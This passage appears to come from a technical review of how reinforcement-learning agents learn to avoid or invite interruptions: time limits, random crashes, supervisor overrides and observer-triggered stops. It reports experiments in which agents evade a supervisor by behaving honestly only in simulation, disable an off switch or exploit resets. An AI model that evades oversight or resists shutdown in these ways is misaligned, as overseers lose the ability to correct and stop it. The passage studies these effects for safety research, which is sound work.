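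Designers can also change the reward so that running longer doesn't earn more. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (2024) proposes grouping several short episodes into a series and reducing the reward for an episode length each time the agent chooses it again. The aim is an agent that pursues its task well at any given length but is neutral about how long it runs. The agent can still influence when it shuts down, but training doesn't favor later shutdowns.

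Whether the update credits the loss to the right action depends on the algorithm. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, studied supervisors who replace an agent's chosen action with another. In one experiment, the agent chose between doing a task in simulation and doing it in reality. Honest work earned 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting a flaw in the reward earned 1 in simulation and 3 in reality. If the agent chose reality, the supervisor first simulated its policy. If the simulated policy exploited the flaw, the supervisor replaced the agent's real action with "abort", which ended the episode with a reward of −3.

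The Q-learning agent chose reality, tried to exploit the flaw, and was stopped repeatedly. Its updates attributed the loss of 3 to "abort", the action that the environment carried out, and did not change the estimated value of exploiting the flaw. Evolution strategies, which vary whole policies and keep the ones that earn the most, produced a policy that evaded the supervisor by working honestly in simulation and exploiting the flaw in reality. Both results appeared in all 100 training runs.

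Langlois and Everitt also tested two versions of Sarsa, which is similar to Q-learning but updates its estimates using the value of the agent's next action instead of the best available one. Empirical Sarsa uses the action that the environment carries out, including any override. It learned to choose the simulation, where the supervisor never intervenes. Virtual Sarsa, which uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy, behaved like Q-learning. On a version of the off-switch grid, Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies learned to disable the switch, while Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa did not. The Q-learning result is consistent with what Orseau and Armstrong had proved.

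This insensitivity to overrides has a drawback. In another grid, the agent could drink whisky that made many of its later actions random, and the two algorithms that left the off switch alone also drank it. The insensitivity also depends on updates that use the forced action, as it did for Rainbow on the off-switch grid. If the updates instead use the action the agent chose, Q-learning learns to avoid the override.

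Finally, an agent may never try the protective action, or may try it too rarely to learn from it. In *Enter the Matrix*, the agent discovered the effect of disabling the button by taking random actions, which took much longer when the button was farther from its work. An interruption can also prevent the exploration that would teach an agent to avoid it. Chane-Sane and colleagues set more than 60 limits for their robot. When breaking any of them always ended the future reward, the robot learned nothing once it was outside the limits, and it earned nothing. For most limits, the successful version capped the termination probability at 5% at first and raised the cap to 25% during training. It earned an average of 683 and exceeded its torque limits 0.5% of the time. *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a paper on catching tumbling space debris, also keeps some termination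 probabilities below 1 so that the agent has room to discover how to satisfy a limit and to recover after breaking it.

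## Fixed time limits

A scheduler that resets the cart after 20 moves does so whatever actions the cart takes, so training should create no pressure to avoid the reset. A fixed limit still changes what an agent learns, and some agents learn as if the limit were a danger found only in certain places.

Pardo and colleagues worked out both effects in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, which they presented at a symposium in 2017 and published in full in 2018.

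### Three agents on one grid

Pardo and colleagues compared three agents that differ in whether they observe the remaining time and in how they count future reward at the time limit during training.

| Agent | Observes the remaining time? | Target at the time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Time-unaware | No | r |
| Time-aware | Yes | r |
| Bootstrapping at the limit | No | r + γV(s′) |

For years, agents were time-unaware by default. *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020) points out that popular benchmark tasks have step limits but leave the number of remaining steps out of the agent's observations.

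The Two-Goal Gridworld shows how the three agents differ. An agent starts in a random cell and has three steps. It earns 50 points for reaching the top-right corner and 20 for reaching the bottom-left corner. It loses 1 point for each move and nothing for staying in place. All three agents used Q-learning on random actions, with a discount factor of 0.99.

The time-aware agent learned the best policy for a three-step limit, which is to go to the nearest goal if there is time to reach it and otherwise stay in place. The time-unaware agent always headed for the nearest goal, so it sometimes took penalized moves that could not get it there in time.

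The agent that bootstrapped at the time limit always headed for the larger goal. This is a poor policy for a three-step episode but the best one if time is unlimited. For example, in a cell next to the smaller goal and five moves from the larger one, the smaller goal is worth 19 points and the larger one about 43, after discounting and move penalties.

### What a visible deadline teaches

Two of the other tasks show what an agent can gain from observing the time remaining. In the Last Moment problem, the agent starts in state A, where it can stay for no reward or jump to state B for a reward of 1. It can't leave B, where it receives a reward of −1 per step until the episode ends. The best policy is to wait in A and jump on the final step, for a total reward of 1. A time-aware agent can learn to do this, but a time-unaware agent can't tell the final step from any other. If the limit is ten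 steps, jumping at a randomly chosen step returns −3.5 on average, so the time-unaware agent does best by never jumping.

In the Queue of Cars task, the agent is driving a car stuck in traffic nine slots from an exit. It earns 1 point for reaching the exit and nothing otherwise. In the 2017 version, Pardo and colleagues gave it 15 steps. Staying in the queue moves the car forward half the time. Overtaking moves it forward 80% of the time but causes a crash 10% of the time, which ends the episode.

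Suppose the car is one slot from the exit. With ten steps left, it has a 99.9% chance of getting out if it stays in the queue and about a 90% chance if it tries to overtake right away. With one step left, the chances are 50% if it stays and 80% if it tries to overtake. A time-aware agent trained with PPO learned to adjust its risks to the time and distance left. Time-unaware agents learned a fixed probability of overtaking at each position, which varied between training runs.

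The crash is a behavior-contingent interruption because overtaking raises the crash hazard by 0.1. The value lost in a crash is whatever the car could still have earned, which is nearly a full point when plenty of time remains and zero on the last step. As a known deadline approaches, it can therefore weaken the pressure to avoid other interruptions.

The same thing happened with Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward for staying upright and moving forward. In this experiment, an episode ended after 300 steps, or earlier if the robot's body dropped too low. The time-aware agent learned to throw itself forward just before the limit, in what Pardo and colleagues call a "photo finish". The dive gained distance, and the agent lost almost no reward by falling because the episode was about to end anyway. The time-unaware agent did not learn to dive. When it was trained without discounting,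 it stood still and collected the bonus for staying upright.

*Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025) finds that when agents must survive on a limited budget, the best policy is risk-seeking over a short time horizon and becomes risk-neutral or risk-averse as the horizon grows. An agent that plans over a shorter period than its owner cares about may therefore take risks that the owner would reject.

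None of these results show an agent resisting the limit. A task with a limit of T steps is like a stack of T copies of the environment. Every action moves the agent down one copy, and any action in the last copy ends the episode. The limit's hazard is 0 for every action before the last step and 1 for every action on the last step, so the agent can't lower it by choosing a different action, however much it would gain from extra time.

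These experiments illustrate the argument but don't put it under much strain, because no agent had an action that could postpone the limit.

### Bootstrapping at the limit

A robot that dives at step 300 is no use to someone who wants it to keep hopping. If the learner bootstraps at the limit instead, the limit no longer gives the agent a reason to dive or otherwise change its behavior near the end. A robot in mid-fall is about to lose all its future reward, so its state at the limit has a low value, while a robot that is still hopping steadily gets credit for the hops to come.

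In the 2017 version, Pardo and colleagues trained agents on Hopper in episodes of at most 200 steps, then let them run for up to a million. Seven of 40 training runs produced an agent that was still hopping at the millionth step, after more than two hours of simulated time. The best agent trained with standard PPO lasted 7,238 steps. The 2018 version repeats the 200-step result in its introduction, but its plotted comparison used 300-step episodes. Bootstrapping clearly outperformed standard PPO there too, for both Hopper and a two-legged walker.

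The method also helped in a task with no natural ending, in which a ball pushes a cube to one target after another. Training episodes lasted 50 steps, usually enough to reach one target. In 1,000-step tests from the 2017 version, the bootstrapping agent reached as many as 36 targets in one episode, compared with 21 for standard PPO.

This approach depends on good value estimates for the states where episodes get cut off. If every episode starts in the same place and ends soon afterward, the agent may never visit the states that come after the cutoff. Pardo and colleagues therefore recommend starting episodes from varied states.

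### When the agent can't see the clock

The claim that exogenous interruptions create no pressure to avoid them is hardest to defend for a time-unaware agent, which can't observe how much time remains. Pardo and colleagues point out that the time limit appears to such an agent as a random chance of ending in each state, and that this apparent chance depends on the agent's own behavior.

An interruption from a fixed time limit is exogenous, but it can look behavior-contingent in the learner's data. Suppose the cart idles in the loading bay for all 20 moves of an episode. The reset follows one of its 20 actions there, so the chance of being cut off in the bay appears to be 1/20, or 1/T for a limit of T steps. If the cart leaves on its first move and never returns, the reset never happens in the bay, and the chance there appears to be zero. The reset comes after move 20 in both cases.

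A false contingency like this can change an agent's behavior. For example, suppose a patrol robot starts each 20-step episode in room A. At every step in A, it has a 10% chance of going through a one-way door to room B. It earns 1 point per step in A and 1.2 in B, and the discount factor is 0.9. The robot is usually in B by the end of the episode, so the reset follows about 7.7% of its actions in B and only 1.5% of its actions in A.

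A Q-learner that can't see the clock and records each reset as a termination will value staying in A at about 8.8 and going to B at about 7.3, so it learns to stay in A. It still prefers A once the robot almost always stays there and only rarely tries the door, though the values become about 6.9 and 6.4. The robot gives up the room with the higher reward because resets seem more common there, although the reset comes at step 20 whichever room the robot is in.

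Staying in A doesn't delay the reset, so it is still strictly true that training has not favored an action that prevents or delays the interruption. But an observer could easily mistake the robot's behavior for an attempt to avoid being reset. Pardo and colleagues measured how hiding the remaining time from the agent lowers scores and destabilizes training, but they did not test whether agents avoid places where timeouts are common.

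### Complete returns and stored experience

The error comes from mixing two kinds of update. When a time-unaware agent leaves a state with time remaining, the update target includes an estimate of future reward, but when it leaves the same state on the last step, the target is only the immediate reward. The agent averages the two targets, and the average is wrong in both situations.

In the Two-Goal Gridworld, this also makes some states look too good. A cell next to the larger goal is worth 49 points. For cells farther out, Pardo and colleagues give the value as

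V(s) = ⅔ · (−1 + γ · V(best neighbor)) + ⅓ · (−1)

because a third of the moves come on the last step. By this formula, cells two, three and four moves from the larger goal are worth about 31, 20 and 12. An agent four moves away can't reach that goal in three steps, but some of the goal's value has leaked out to its cell through the cells in between.

Methods that learn from complete returns, such as REINFORCE, don't have this problem. An episode that starts four moves from the goal never includes the 50 points, so they can't affect what the agent learns from that episode. Complete returns also correct the patrol robot's mistake. A robot that can't see the clock is equally likely to leave A at every step it spends there, so the distribution of remaining times is the same when it leaves as when it stays. Going to B earns at least as much as staying, however much time is left, so the average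 update favors B.

Complete returns don't replace the missing information, however. In the Last Moment problem, an agent trained this way still can't tell when to jump.

Stored experience makes the false contingency worse. Many learners keep past steps in a replay buffer and train on random samples from it, which stabilizes neural network training. But timeouts happen in different places as the agent's behavior changes. An agent that used to get stuck in one corner may have many timeouts from that corner in its buffer, and it keeps learning from them after it stops going there.

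Pardo and colleagues tested this on a grid with a fixed start and goal, a penalty of 1 point per step and a limit of 200 steps. When the Q-learner treated timeouts as terminations, its performance fell quickly as the replay buffer grew. When it bootstrapped at the limit, it learned much faster and buffer size made almost no difference. Because the agent lost a point at every step, recording a timeout as a termination made the state before it look better than it was, so a false contingency can attract an agent as well as repel it.

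Showing the agent the clock also fixes the problem, but it can create a different one. *Bad Habits* (2023) describes a maze in which the agent sees its location and the time. If the agent always starts in the same cell and follows the same route, it can work out its location from the time alone. It may then learn a sequence such as "turn left at step 4" and ignore its observed location. If something moved it off its usual route, it would go wrong.

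Many time-unaware agents do well anyway, and Pardo and colleagues suggest several reasons. The limit may be so long that agents rarely reach it, as in Atari games with a five-minute cap. Observations such as the distance traveled may reveal roughly how much time has passed. Heavy discounting also reduces the effect of a distant cutoff. A false contingency is most likely to matter when episodes are short, the agent returns to the same states at different times, and the learner bootstraps everywhere except at the limit.

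### Later work on limits and resets

Later experiments support bootstrapping at the limit. In *Learning to Locomote* (2020), Reda, Tao and van de Panne tested it on simulated walking and running robots with TD3, an actor-critic algorithm that learns from stored experience. They ran each experiment ten times with a limit of 1,000 steps. Bootstrapping improved performance significantly, most for the four-legged Ant and the running HalfCheetah, which reached the time limit more often than the other robots.

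The method has since become routine. Milosevic and colleagues describe it as standard practice for algorithms that learn from data gathered by earlier policies. *rl-triton* (2026), a set of fast training routines, has a built-in distinction between termination and truncation.

Mistakes about time limits can also distort how people judge a finished policy. *Offline Policy Evaluation for Manipulation Policies via Discounted Liveness Formulation* (2026) considers robot episodes that ran out of time before the robot reached its goal. Counting these episodes as failures assumes the robot would never have succeeded, which makes the policy look worse than it is. Bootstrapping reduces this bias.

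*Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) replaces some of the guesswork with observation by letting episodes run past the nominal limit. If rewards are at most r_max in size, the reward still missing after n extra steps is at most

r_max · γⁿ / (1 − γ)

With rewards of at most 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, about 460 extra steps bring the missing reward below 1 point.

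Farrahi and Mahmood (2025), in *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic*, studied what happens without time limits. They trained a simulated arm to touch a series of targets, either returning it to its starting position every 50 steps or never resetting it. The learner recorded nothing at the resets, so they could not count as a loss. Without resets, most of the ten runs failed or learned much more slowly, because the arm kept getting stuck in one position. The resets helped by moving the arm to states from which it could learn.

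Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, found a similar benefit from random resets that had the same small probability at every step. They also studied resets triggered by falling, which the agent can influence. With these resets, the results depended on whether the learner counted rewards earned after the reset. A simulated humanoid trained to count them fell about 164 times in 10,000 steps, despite a 10-point penalty for each fall. One trained to count rewards only up to the reset fell about once. The first humanoid moved more aggressively and earned 8.0 points per step, compared with 6.2 for the second.

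Farrahi and Mahmood saw an extreme case of this in Hopper. When training counted the rewards after each fall and falling had no added penalty, the robot could do best by repeatedly diving forward, falling and being set upright again. It stopped doing so after they removed the bonus for staying up and subtracted 500 points per fall. An agent can't exploit a reset that comes every 50 steps in this way, because it can't change when the reset happens.

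Zhou, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn's *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search* (2026) provides the most direct evidence about resets outside the agent's control. They trained Q-learning agents on a large grid with the goal 40 moves from the start. They sent the agent back to the start either at fixed intervals or at random, and the learner made no update for the reset itself. Moderate reset rates sped up learning under both schedules. Fixed intervals gave the larger gain, but performance dropped sharply when the resets came too often, because they cut off trips that would have reached the goal.

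In a second task, the agent had to walk along a cliff edge in occasional gusts of wind. Random resets again made learning faster, and the agents settled on the same route as without them. Heavier discounting, in contrast, moved the best route farther from the edge. The resets left the route unchanged only because the learner ignored them. If it had recorded them as terminations, a constant chance of being reset would have acted like heavier discounting and could have changed the route too.

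## Random crashes

Random crashes are exogenous, but they can still change which tasks are worth starting. Which attempts crash is also a matter of luck, so a harmless action can look dangerous in a small sample.

### Crashes as discounting

If a crash forfeits all later reward, a constant hazard of h per step acts like a discount factor of 1 − h, because the agent survives t steps with probability (1 − h)^t. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) states that this equivalence holds for every policy, state and action. If the learner also discounts, the two factors multiply, so a discount factor of 0.99 and a hazard of 5% act like a single discount factor of 0.9405.

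Suppose an agent can attempt one of two tasks per episode. The first takes 10 steps and gives a reward of 1, and the second takes 30 steps and gives a reward of 2. The agent receives the reward only if it survives every step, including the last, and the learner applies no other discounting.

| Hazard per step | Value of the 10-step task | Value of the 30-step task | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
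| 0.01 | 0.99¹⁰ × 1 = 0.904 | 0.99³⁰ × 2 = 1.479 | 30-step task |
| 0.05 | 0.95¹⁰ × 1 = 0.599 | 0.95³⁰ × 2 = 0.429 | 10-step task |

The choice flips at a hazard of about 3.4%, where the agent has a 50% chance of surviving the 20 extra steps, which exactly offsets the doubled reward.

The same pressure applies to steps within a task. A five-step check of the agent's work is worthwhile only if it raises the reward by at least about 5% at a hazard of 0.01 per step, or about 29% at a hazard of 0.05. Frequent crashes can therefore train an agent to skip checks, even though its actions don't change the hazard.

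### Does hurrying count as avoidance?

At a hazard of 0.05 per step, an agent that switches from the 30-step task to the 10-step task cuts the share of its attempts that crash from 79% to 40%. The switch only shortens the agent's exposure to crashes and doesn't make the computer run any longer.

An agent can even learn to prefer shorter tasks without experiencing a crash. Fedus and colleagues built a small environment called Pathworld, where the agent's only decision is which of several paths to follow to the end. The first path is 1 step long and gives a reward of 1, the second is 4 steps long and gives 2, the third is 9 steps long and gives 3, and so on. During training, nothing stopped the agent, but the learner discounted later rewards. In testing, the agent faced a random risk of dying at every step, and the researchers counted rewards without discounting. The values it had learned closely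 matched the true values under this risk, which peak at the fourth and fifth paths and then decline. An agent that follows these values gives up larger rewards to finish sooner, and it can't have learned to do so by avoiding interruptions, because training contained none.

For random crashes, training creates pressure to avoid interruption only if the agent's behavior affects whether the interruption happens, provided that "avoid" means prevent or delay. If "avoid" includes anything that makes interrupted attempts rarer, the claim is false, because crashes outside the agent's control still favor shorter tasks. The broader claim could be made true by calling a crash behavior-contingent whenever the agent can choose how long to work. But almost every interruption would then qualify, including a citywide power failure, and the distinction would no longer separate an agent that works quickly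 from one that tampers with its off switch.

Hurrying can still matter for safety, because a fast agent may finish before a supervisor has time to react. The agent would also benefit from a way to prevent crashes. In the two-task example, lowering the hazard from 0.05 to 0.01 would raise the value of its best option from 0.599 to 1.479. If the agent ever gets an action that lowers the hazard, further training can favor that action.

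### Hazards that change over time

Real hazards are rarely constant. *Online Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Episode Lengths* (Mandal, Radanović and colleagues, 2023) covers episodes whose length H follows any fixed probability distribution. The length is drawn at the start of each episode, and the agent doesn't know it. The weight on the reward at step t is again the chance that the episode lasts that long, P(H ≥ t). These weights shrink by the same factor at every step if the hazard is constant, but under other distributions they can shrink faster at some steps than at others.

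When the hazard varies over time, its timing affects which task has the higher expected reward. If the hazard is 5% per step for the first 10 steps and zero afterward, both tasks carry the same risk, and the 30-step task has the higher expected reward (1.197 versus 0.599). If the first 10 steps are safe and the hazard is 5% per step from then on, the 10-step task has the higher expected reward (1 versus 0.717).

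The agent may gain by saving anything it can't recover, such as the warehouse robot's battery charge, until a dangerous period is over, so the best action can depend on how much time has passed. Waiting doesn't help the agent survive the period, since a crash during the wait also ends the episode. Mandal and colleagues' algorithm keeps a separate table of action values for each step, up to a point after which little reward remains. If the distribution of episode lengths is unknown, the algorithm estimates it from past episodes.

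This equivalence holds only if the agent cannot influence the length. Mandal and colleagues contrast their setting with tasks that end when the agent reaches a goal, where each policy produces its own distribution of lengths and the equivalence fails. One of their own examples, visits to an online platform, may be closer to these tasks. They describe the visits as having a predictable distribution of lengths, but if the platform's recommendations affect how long people stay, the end of a visit is behavior-contingent.

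### Hazards that nobody knows

An agent may also run on a machine whose reliability it doesn't know. Suppose half the machines have a hazard of 1% per step and half have 7%, for an average of 4%. At a known hazard of 4%, the 10-step task is better, by 0.665 to 0.588. When the hazard is unknown, the 30-step task is better, by 0.853 to 0.694, because most of its value comes from the reliable machines.

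Survival is also evidence that the machine is reliable. The average hazard is 3.1% among machines still running after 10 steps and 2.3% among those still running after 20. Pooled crash records would show a falling hazard because the unreliable machines drop out, even though no machine has become safer. This decline could be mistaken for agents getting better at protecting themselves the longer they run.

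Fedus and colleagues, drawing on a 1998 analysis by Sozou, show what happens when the hazard follows an exponential distribution with mean k. The chance of surviving to time t is then

1 / (1 + kt)

This is hyperbolic discounting, which falls steeply at first and then levels off. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) derives a more general version and notes that an agent's preferences may change over time as its expected hazard changes. In the example with two kinds of machine, if the reward for the 30-step task were 1.5 instead of 2, the 10-step task would have the higher expected reward at the start (0.694 versus 0.640). After 20 idle steps without a crash, the 30-step task would have the higher expected reward (0.900 versus 0.811).

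### How bad luck can look like a bad action

Discounting and crashes give the same average return, but crashes add noise to the individual returns that a policy-gradient method learns from. With a discount factor of 0.95 and no crashes, the 10-step task returns 0.599 every time. With a hazard of 5% and no discounting, it returns 1 on about 60% of attempts and 0 on the rest.

Suppose the cart can pass a pillar on the left or the right. Both ways take the same time, and 10% of trips crash on each side. A completed trip returns 1 and a crashed trip returns 0. The cart makes ten trips, five on each side, and the only crash happens on the left. The baseline is the average return, 0.9.

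| Side | Completed trips | Crashed trips | Total relative to the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 4 × 0.1 = 0.4 | 1 × (−0.9) = −0.9 | −0.5 |
| Right | 5 × 0.1 = 0.5 | None | +0.5 |

The update makes the cart more likely to go right. If the policy has a single adjustable number, the log-odds of going left, and the algorithm averages over the ten trips with a step size of 1, the chance of going left falls from 50% to 48.8%. The algorithm applies the same penalty to every other choice the cart made on the crashed trip, including flashing its light if it happened to do so.

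In another batch, the crash could just as easily happen on the right. With five trips per side, one side has more crashes than the other in about 54% of batches. Each side is equally likely to have more, so the errors cancel on average. The same would be true of an emergency stop that misfires equally often on both sides.

Larger batches reduce the noise. If the cart picks a side at random on each trip and the baseline is 0.9, the average update has a standard deviation of 0.15/√N for a batch of N trips. This is 0.047 for 10 trips and 0.0047 for 1,000. The update of −0.05 in the example was about the size of one standard deviation for 10 trips, so bad luck of that size is common.

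A good baseline also reduces noise. Without one, each completed trip counts a full point in favor of its side, so even a batch with no crashes pushes the policy toward whichever side the cart happened to use more often. This makes the variance ten times as large, and the learner would need ten times as many trips to bring the noise down to the same level. The baseline can't remove the remaining noise, because nothing predicts which trips will crash.

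Small real effects are hard to tell from luck. If passing on the left raised the crash rate from 10% to 12%, the average update would favor the right by only 0.005. The batch would need about 3,900 trips for this effect to be twice the size of the noise.

Errors that cancel on average can still shape a particular agent. When two actions are equally good, training doesn't correct a chance shift toward one of them, so one run may drift to the left and another to the right. A real difference in hazard pushes every run the same way. Comparing independent runs is therefore a useful check, since a habit that appears in only some of them may be due to chance. A habit that appears in all of them needs another explanation, but not necessarily that the agent can influence the interruption. For example, agents in every run may learn to hurry even when crashes are random.

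### Superstition in pigeons

Psychologists have argued about a similar problem in animals since B. F. Skinner's *'Superstition' in the Pigeon* (1948). Skinner put hungry pigeons in a cage where a timer delivered food at regular intervals, typically every 15 seconds, whatever the birds did. Six of the eight birds developed a clear ritual. One turned counterclockwise, another thrust its head into an upper corner, and two swung their heads like pendulums.

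Skinner argued that food strengthened whatever the bird happened to be doing when it arrived. The bird then did this more often, so it was more likely to be doing it when food next came. One bird developed a hopping step and, after the food stopped, made more than 10,000 responses before the habit died out.

A crash makes the preceding action rarer, so that action is less likely to come before the next crash. The effect therefore doesn't reinforce itself. But a learner may stop trying a harmless action and never collect the experience that would correct the mistake.

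Skinner noted that because the food came at fixed times, it tended to coincide with whatever pigeons usually do 15 seconds after eating. Their behavior was therefore regularly related to the food, even though the birds had no influence over it. A fixed time limit creates the same kind of false contingency when an agent tends to be in the same place at the end of each episode.

Later experiments cast doubt on Skinner's explanation. Staddon and Simmelhag (1971), in *The "Superstition" Experiment*, repeated the study and found that pigeons came to share one response, pecking near the food opening shortly before food was due. Timberlake and Lucas (1985), in *The Basis of Superstitious Behavior*, gave four pigeons food every 15 seconds and recorded their behavior every 3 seconds. All four soon behaved almost identically. They often circled away from the food hopper just after it closed, then bobbed,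 stepped and bumped along the wall beside it until it opened again.

If chance pairings of behavior and food had shaped the birds' habits, different birds should have learned different ones. Timberlake and Lucas concluded that the behavior probably came from how pigeons naturally look for food. When they put the hopper in the middle of the floor, the birds circled it instead, much as pigeons do when foraging on the ground. The first experiment didn't rule out some contribution from chance, and Skinner stood by his observation in *Upon Further Reflection*, writing that he had repeated it many times. Chance pairings do add noise to learning algorithms, but the pigeons' behavior is weak evidence that such pairings produce lasting habits in animals.

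Animals can also learn whether one event makes another more likely, not just whether the two happen close together. In *Reward and Punishment*, a textbook chapter, Staddon describes Rescorla's work with rats that received shocks at random times. The rats learned to fear a signal when shocks came only during it. They did not learn to fear it when shocks were just as likely without it, although the signal and the shocks still often coincided. Staddon adds that an animal can test a suspected link between its own behavior and an outcome by behaving differently and seeing whether the link holds. Exploration lets a learning algorithm do the same, and an experimenter would also vary the agent's behavior to establish whether an interruption is exogenous.

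### Random shocks that rats could influence

An event can be random and still depend on behavior, as in the off-switch grid. In Herrnstein and Hineline's *Negative Reinforcement as Shock-Frequency Reduction* (1966), rats received electric shocks at random times, with no warning signal, but could make the shocks less frequent by pressing a lever.

*The Behavior of Pigeons Under Free-Operant Schedules of Shock Avoidance* (Jowaisas, 1977) describes the design. After each shock, the chance of another was 0.3 in every 2 seconds, which averages about 9 shocks per minute. A press lowered the chance to 0.1, or about 3 shocks per minute, until the next shock restored the higher chance. Further presses before that shock had no effect. On average, the next shock came after about 7 seconds if the rat did nothing and 20 seconds if it pressed immediately, though a shock could still follow within 2 seconds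 of a press.

The rats learned to press, and Herrnstein and Hineline obtained 15 learning curves from 16 animals, some rising at once and others only after a delay. Rats pressed more when pressing reduced the shock rate more, as the argument about changes in hazard predicts. The shocks didn't end the session, so they were penalties rather than interruptions, but the experiment shows that random timing doesn't prevent an animal from learning to avoid something it can influence.

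The rats also kept pressing for a time after pressing no longer affected the shock rate, and they pressed more in total if the earlier reduction in shocks had been small. Some made as many as 20,000 further presses. Behavior learned from contingent shocks can therefore continue long after the shocks become exogenous.

A press both lowered the shock rate and delayed the next shock, so later researchers questioned which effect the rats had learned from. As Jowaisas recounts, Hineline separated the two effects in 1970. In each 20-second cycle, a press moved a single shock from the 8th second to the 18th without changing the number of shocks, and rats typically pressed in 85% of cycles. Gardner and Lewis found in 1976 that most rats would accept up to twice as many shocks in exchange for a delay of more than two and a half minutes. Postponing a shock can therefore teach avoidance even when it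 doesn't lower the shock rate.

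## State-dependent interruption, and when agents seek it

When a supervisor stops an agent for what it did, the stop is a clue to what the supervisor dislikes. An agent that learns from these stops can change its behavior so that they come later or not at all. Whether it has a reason to do so depends on what it expects from the rest of the episode. If it expects to lose points by continuing, the same stops can teach it to misbehave in order to be stopped.

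### An observer who keeps a tally

Tennenholtz and colleagues modeled an observer who loses patience as an agent's mistakes add up, such as a passenger in a self-driving car. The observer puts a cost on each action in each state, and the agent never sees these costs. Each step has four parts:

1. The agent acts and receives a reward between 0 and 1.
2. The observer adds the cost of the action to the total for the episode.
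3. The observer may stop the agent, with a probability that depends on the total.
4. If the observer stops the agent, it earns 0 at every remaining step. Otherwise it moves on to the next state.

With a total cost of C, the probability of a stop is

P(stop) = ρ(C − b), where ρ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The function ρ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. It equals one half when C equals b, so b sets the observer's tolerance. Costs can be negative, so good conduct can make up for earlier mistakes.

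If no action has a cost, C stays at 0 and the interruptions are exogenous. The probability of a stop is ρ(−b) at every step, so the probability of continuing is

1 − ρ(−b) = 1 − 1/(1 + e^b) = 1/(1 + e^(−b)) = ρ(b)

The constant hazard then acts like a discount factor of ρ(b). Tennenholtz and colleagues give the discount factor as ρ(−b), but that is the probability of a stop. With b = 3, the agent has a 4.7% chance of being stopped at each step, so the discount factor is 0.953. A discount factor of 0.047 would make the agent ignore almost everything after the next step. Later in the paper, they correctly use one minus the stopping probability.

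Costs make the interruptions depend on the agent's behavior. For example, a driver on an endless road earns 1 point per step, and the passenger dislikes it when the car collects coins. Each coin has a cost of 1, and b is 3.

| Coins collected so far | Chance of a stop at each step | Average number of steps left if the driver collects no more |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.7% | 21.1 |
| 1 | 11.9% | 8.4 |
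| 2 | 26.9% | 3.7 |
| 3 | 50.0% | 2.0 |
| 4 | 73.1% | 1.4 |

The first coin raises the hazard by only 7 percentage points, compared with 23 for the fourth. But the driver loses 12.7 steps of reward from the first coin and only 0.6 from the fourth, because a driver with three coins already has little future reward left to lose. The incentive to behave well is therefore strongest for an agent with a clean record.

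### Evidence from steps without a stop

The agent has to work out the costs from the stops, which are rare. Tennenholtz and colleagues point out that it can also learn from every step at which the observer lets it continue. Each step is like a toss of a weighted coin, and both outcomes say something about the weight. Their method picks the costs that make the whole record most likely. In simplified form, it maximizes

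the sum of log(1 − P(stop)) over steps without a stop + the sum of log P(stop) over steps with one

A further term keeps the estimated costs from growing too large.

In the driving example, suppose a coin raises the log-odds of a stop by either 0 or 2. After one coin, the hazard is 4.7% in the first case and 26.9% in the second. Ten further steps without a stop have a probability of 61.5% in the first case and 4.4% in the second, so they favor the first by 14 to 1. A stop at the next step would favor the second by only 5.7 to 1, so the combined evidence would still favor the first.

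Tennenholtz and colleagues prove that the error in each estimated cost shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of times the agent has tried that action in that state. Learning is slowest when the observer is very strict or very lenient. A very strict observer stops nearly every episode after the first step, whatever the agent does, while a very lenient one lets episodes run so long that it is hard to tell which actions led to a stop.

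The estimated costs describe what the observer reacts to. If a passenger never notices coins collected at night, the model assigns them no cost, and the agent has no reason to avoid collecting them.

### Driving and arcade games

To test the idea with neural networks, Tennenholtz and colleagues built a policy-gradient method called TermPG. Three networks estimate the costs, and the agent uses the lowest estimate, which encourages it to try actions whose costs are uncertain. The agent observes the estimated running total of costs, and TermPG discounts future reward by the estimated chance that the episode will last long enough for the agent to receive it.

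The researchers tested TermPG in Backseat Driver, a game in which a car earns reward for overtaking others on a five-lane road. In one version, the simulated passenger disliked coins. In another, they asked five people to stop recorded drives that caused "continual discomfort," trained a model on the resulting 512 stops, and used it as the passenger. They also used four small arcade games from the MinAtar collection, in which the observer had hidden dislikes unrelated to the score. In Breakout, for instance, the observer disliked the paddle staying near the sides of the screen.

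| Task | Ordinary policy gradient | Same, with a fixed penalty per stop | TermPG | TermPG without survival discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, coins | 5.3 | 5.9 | 8.7 | 6.9 |
| Driving, human stops | 4.9 | 7.4 | 8.3 | 5.9 |
| Space Invaders | 5.2 | 7.6 | 9.7 | 4.4 |
| Seaquest | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 0.5 | 8.2 | 0.5 |
| Asterix | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.8 |

The numbers are average rewards, not counting penalties. TermPG had the highest average of these four methods in every task, though its lead in Asterix was within the noise. Adding a penalty based on the estimated costs raised TermPG's score with human stops to 11.8 but cut its score in Breakout to 2.3. An ordinary policy gradient with a memory of past steps had all the information it needed to find the best policy but scored only 3.4 in the coin task. An agent can therefore influence its interruptions and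 remember its own behavior, yet still learn little from being stopped.

The scores are indirect evidence of avoidance, since they measure reward and not the number of stops. The survival discount mattered most in Breakout, where removing it eliminated the entire gain.

### Falling over

Simulated walking robots provide a more familiar example of state-dependent interruption. In many standard tasks, the episode ends when the robot falls, which it can prevent by keeping its balance.

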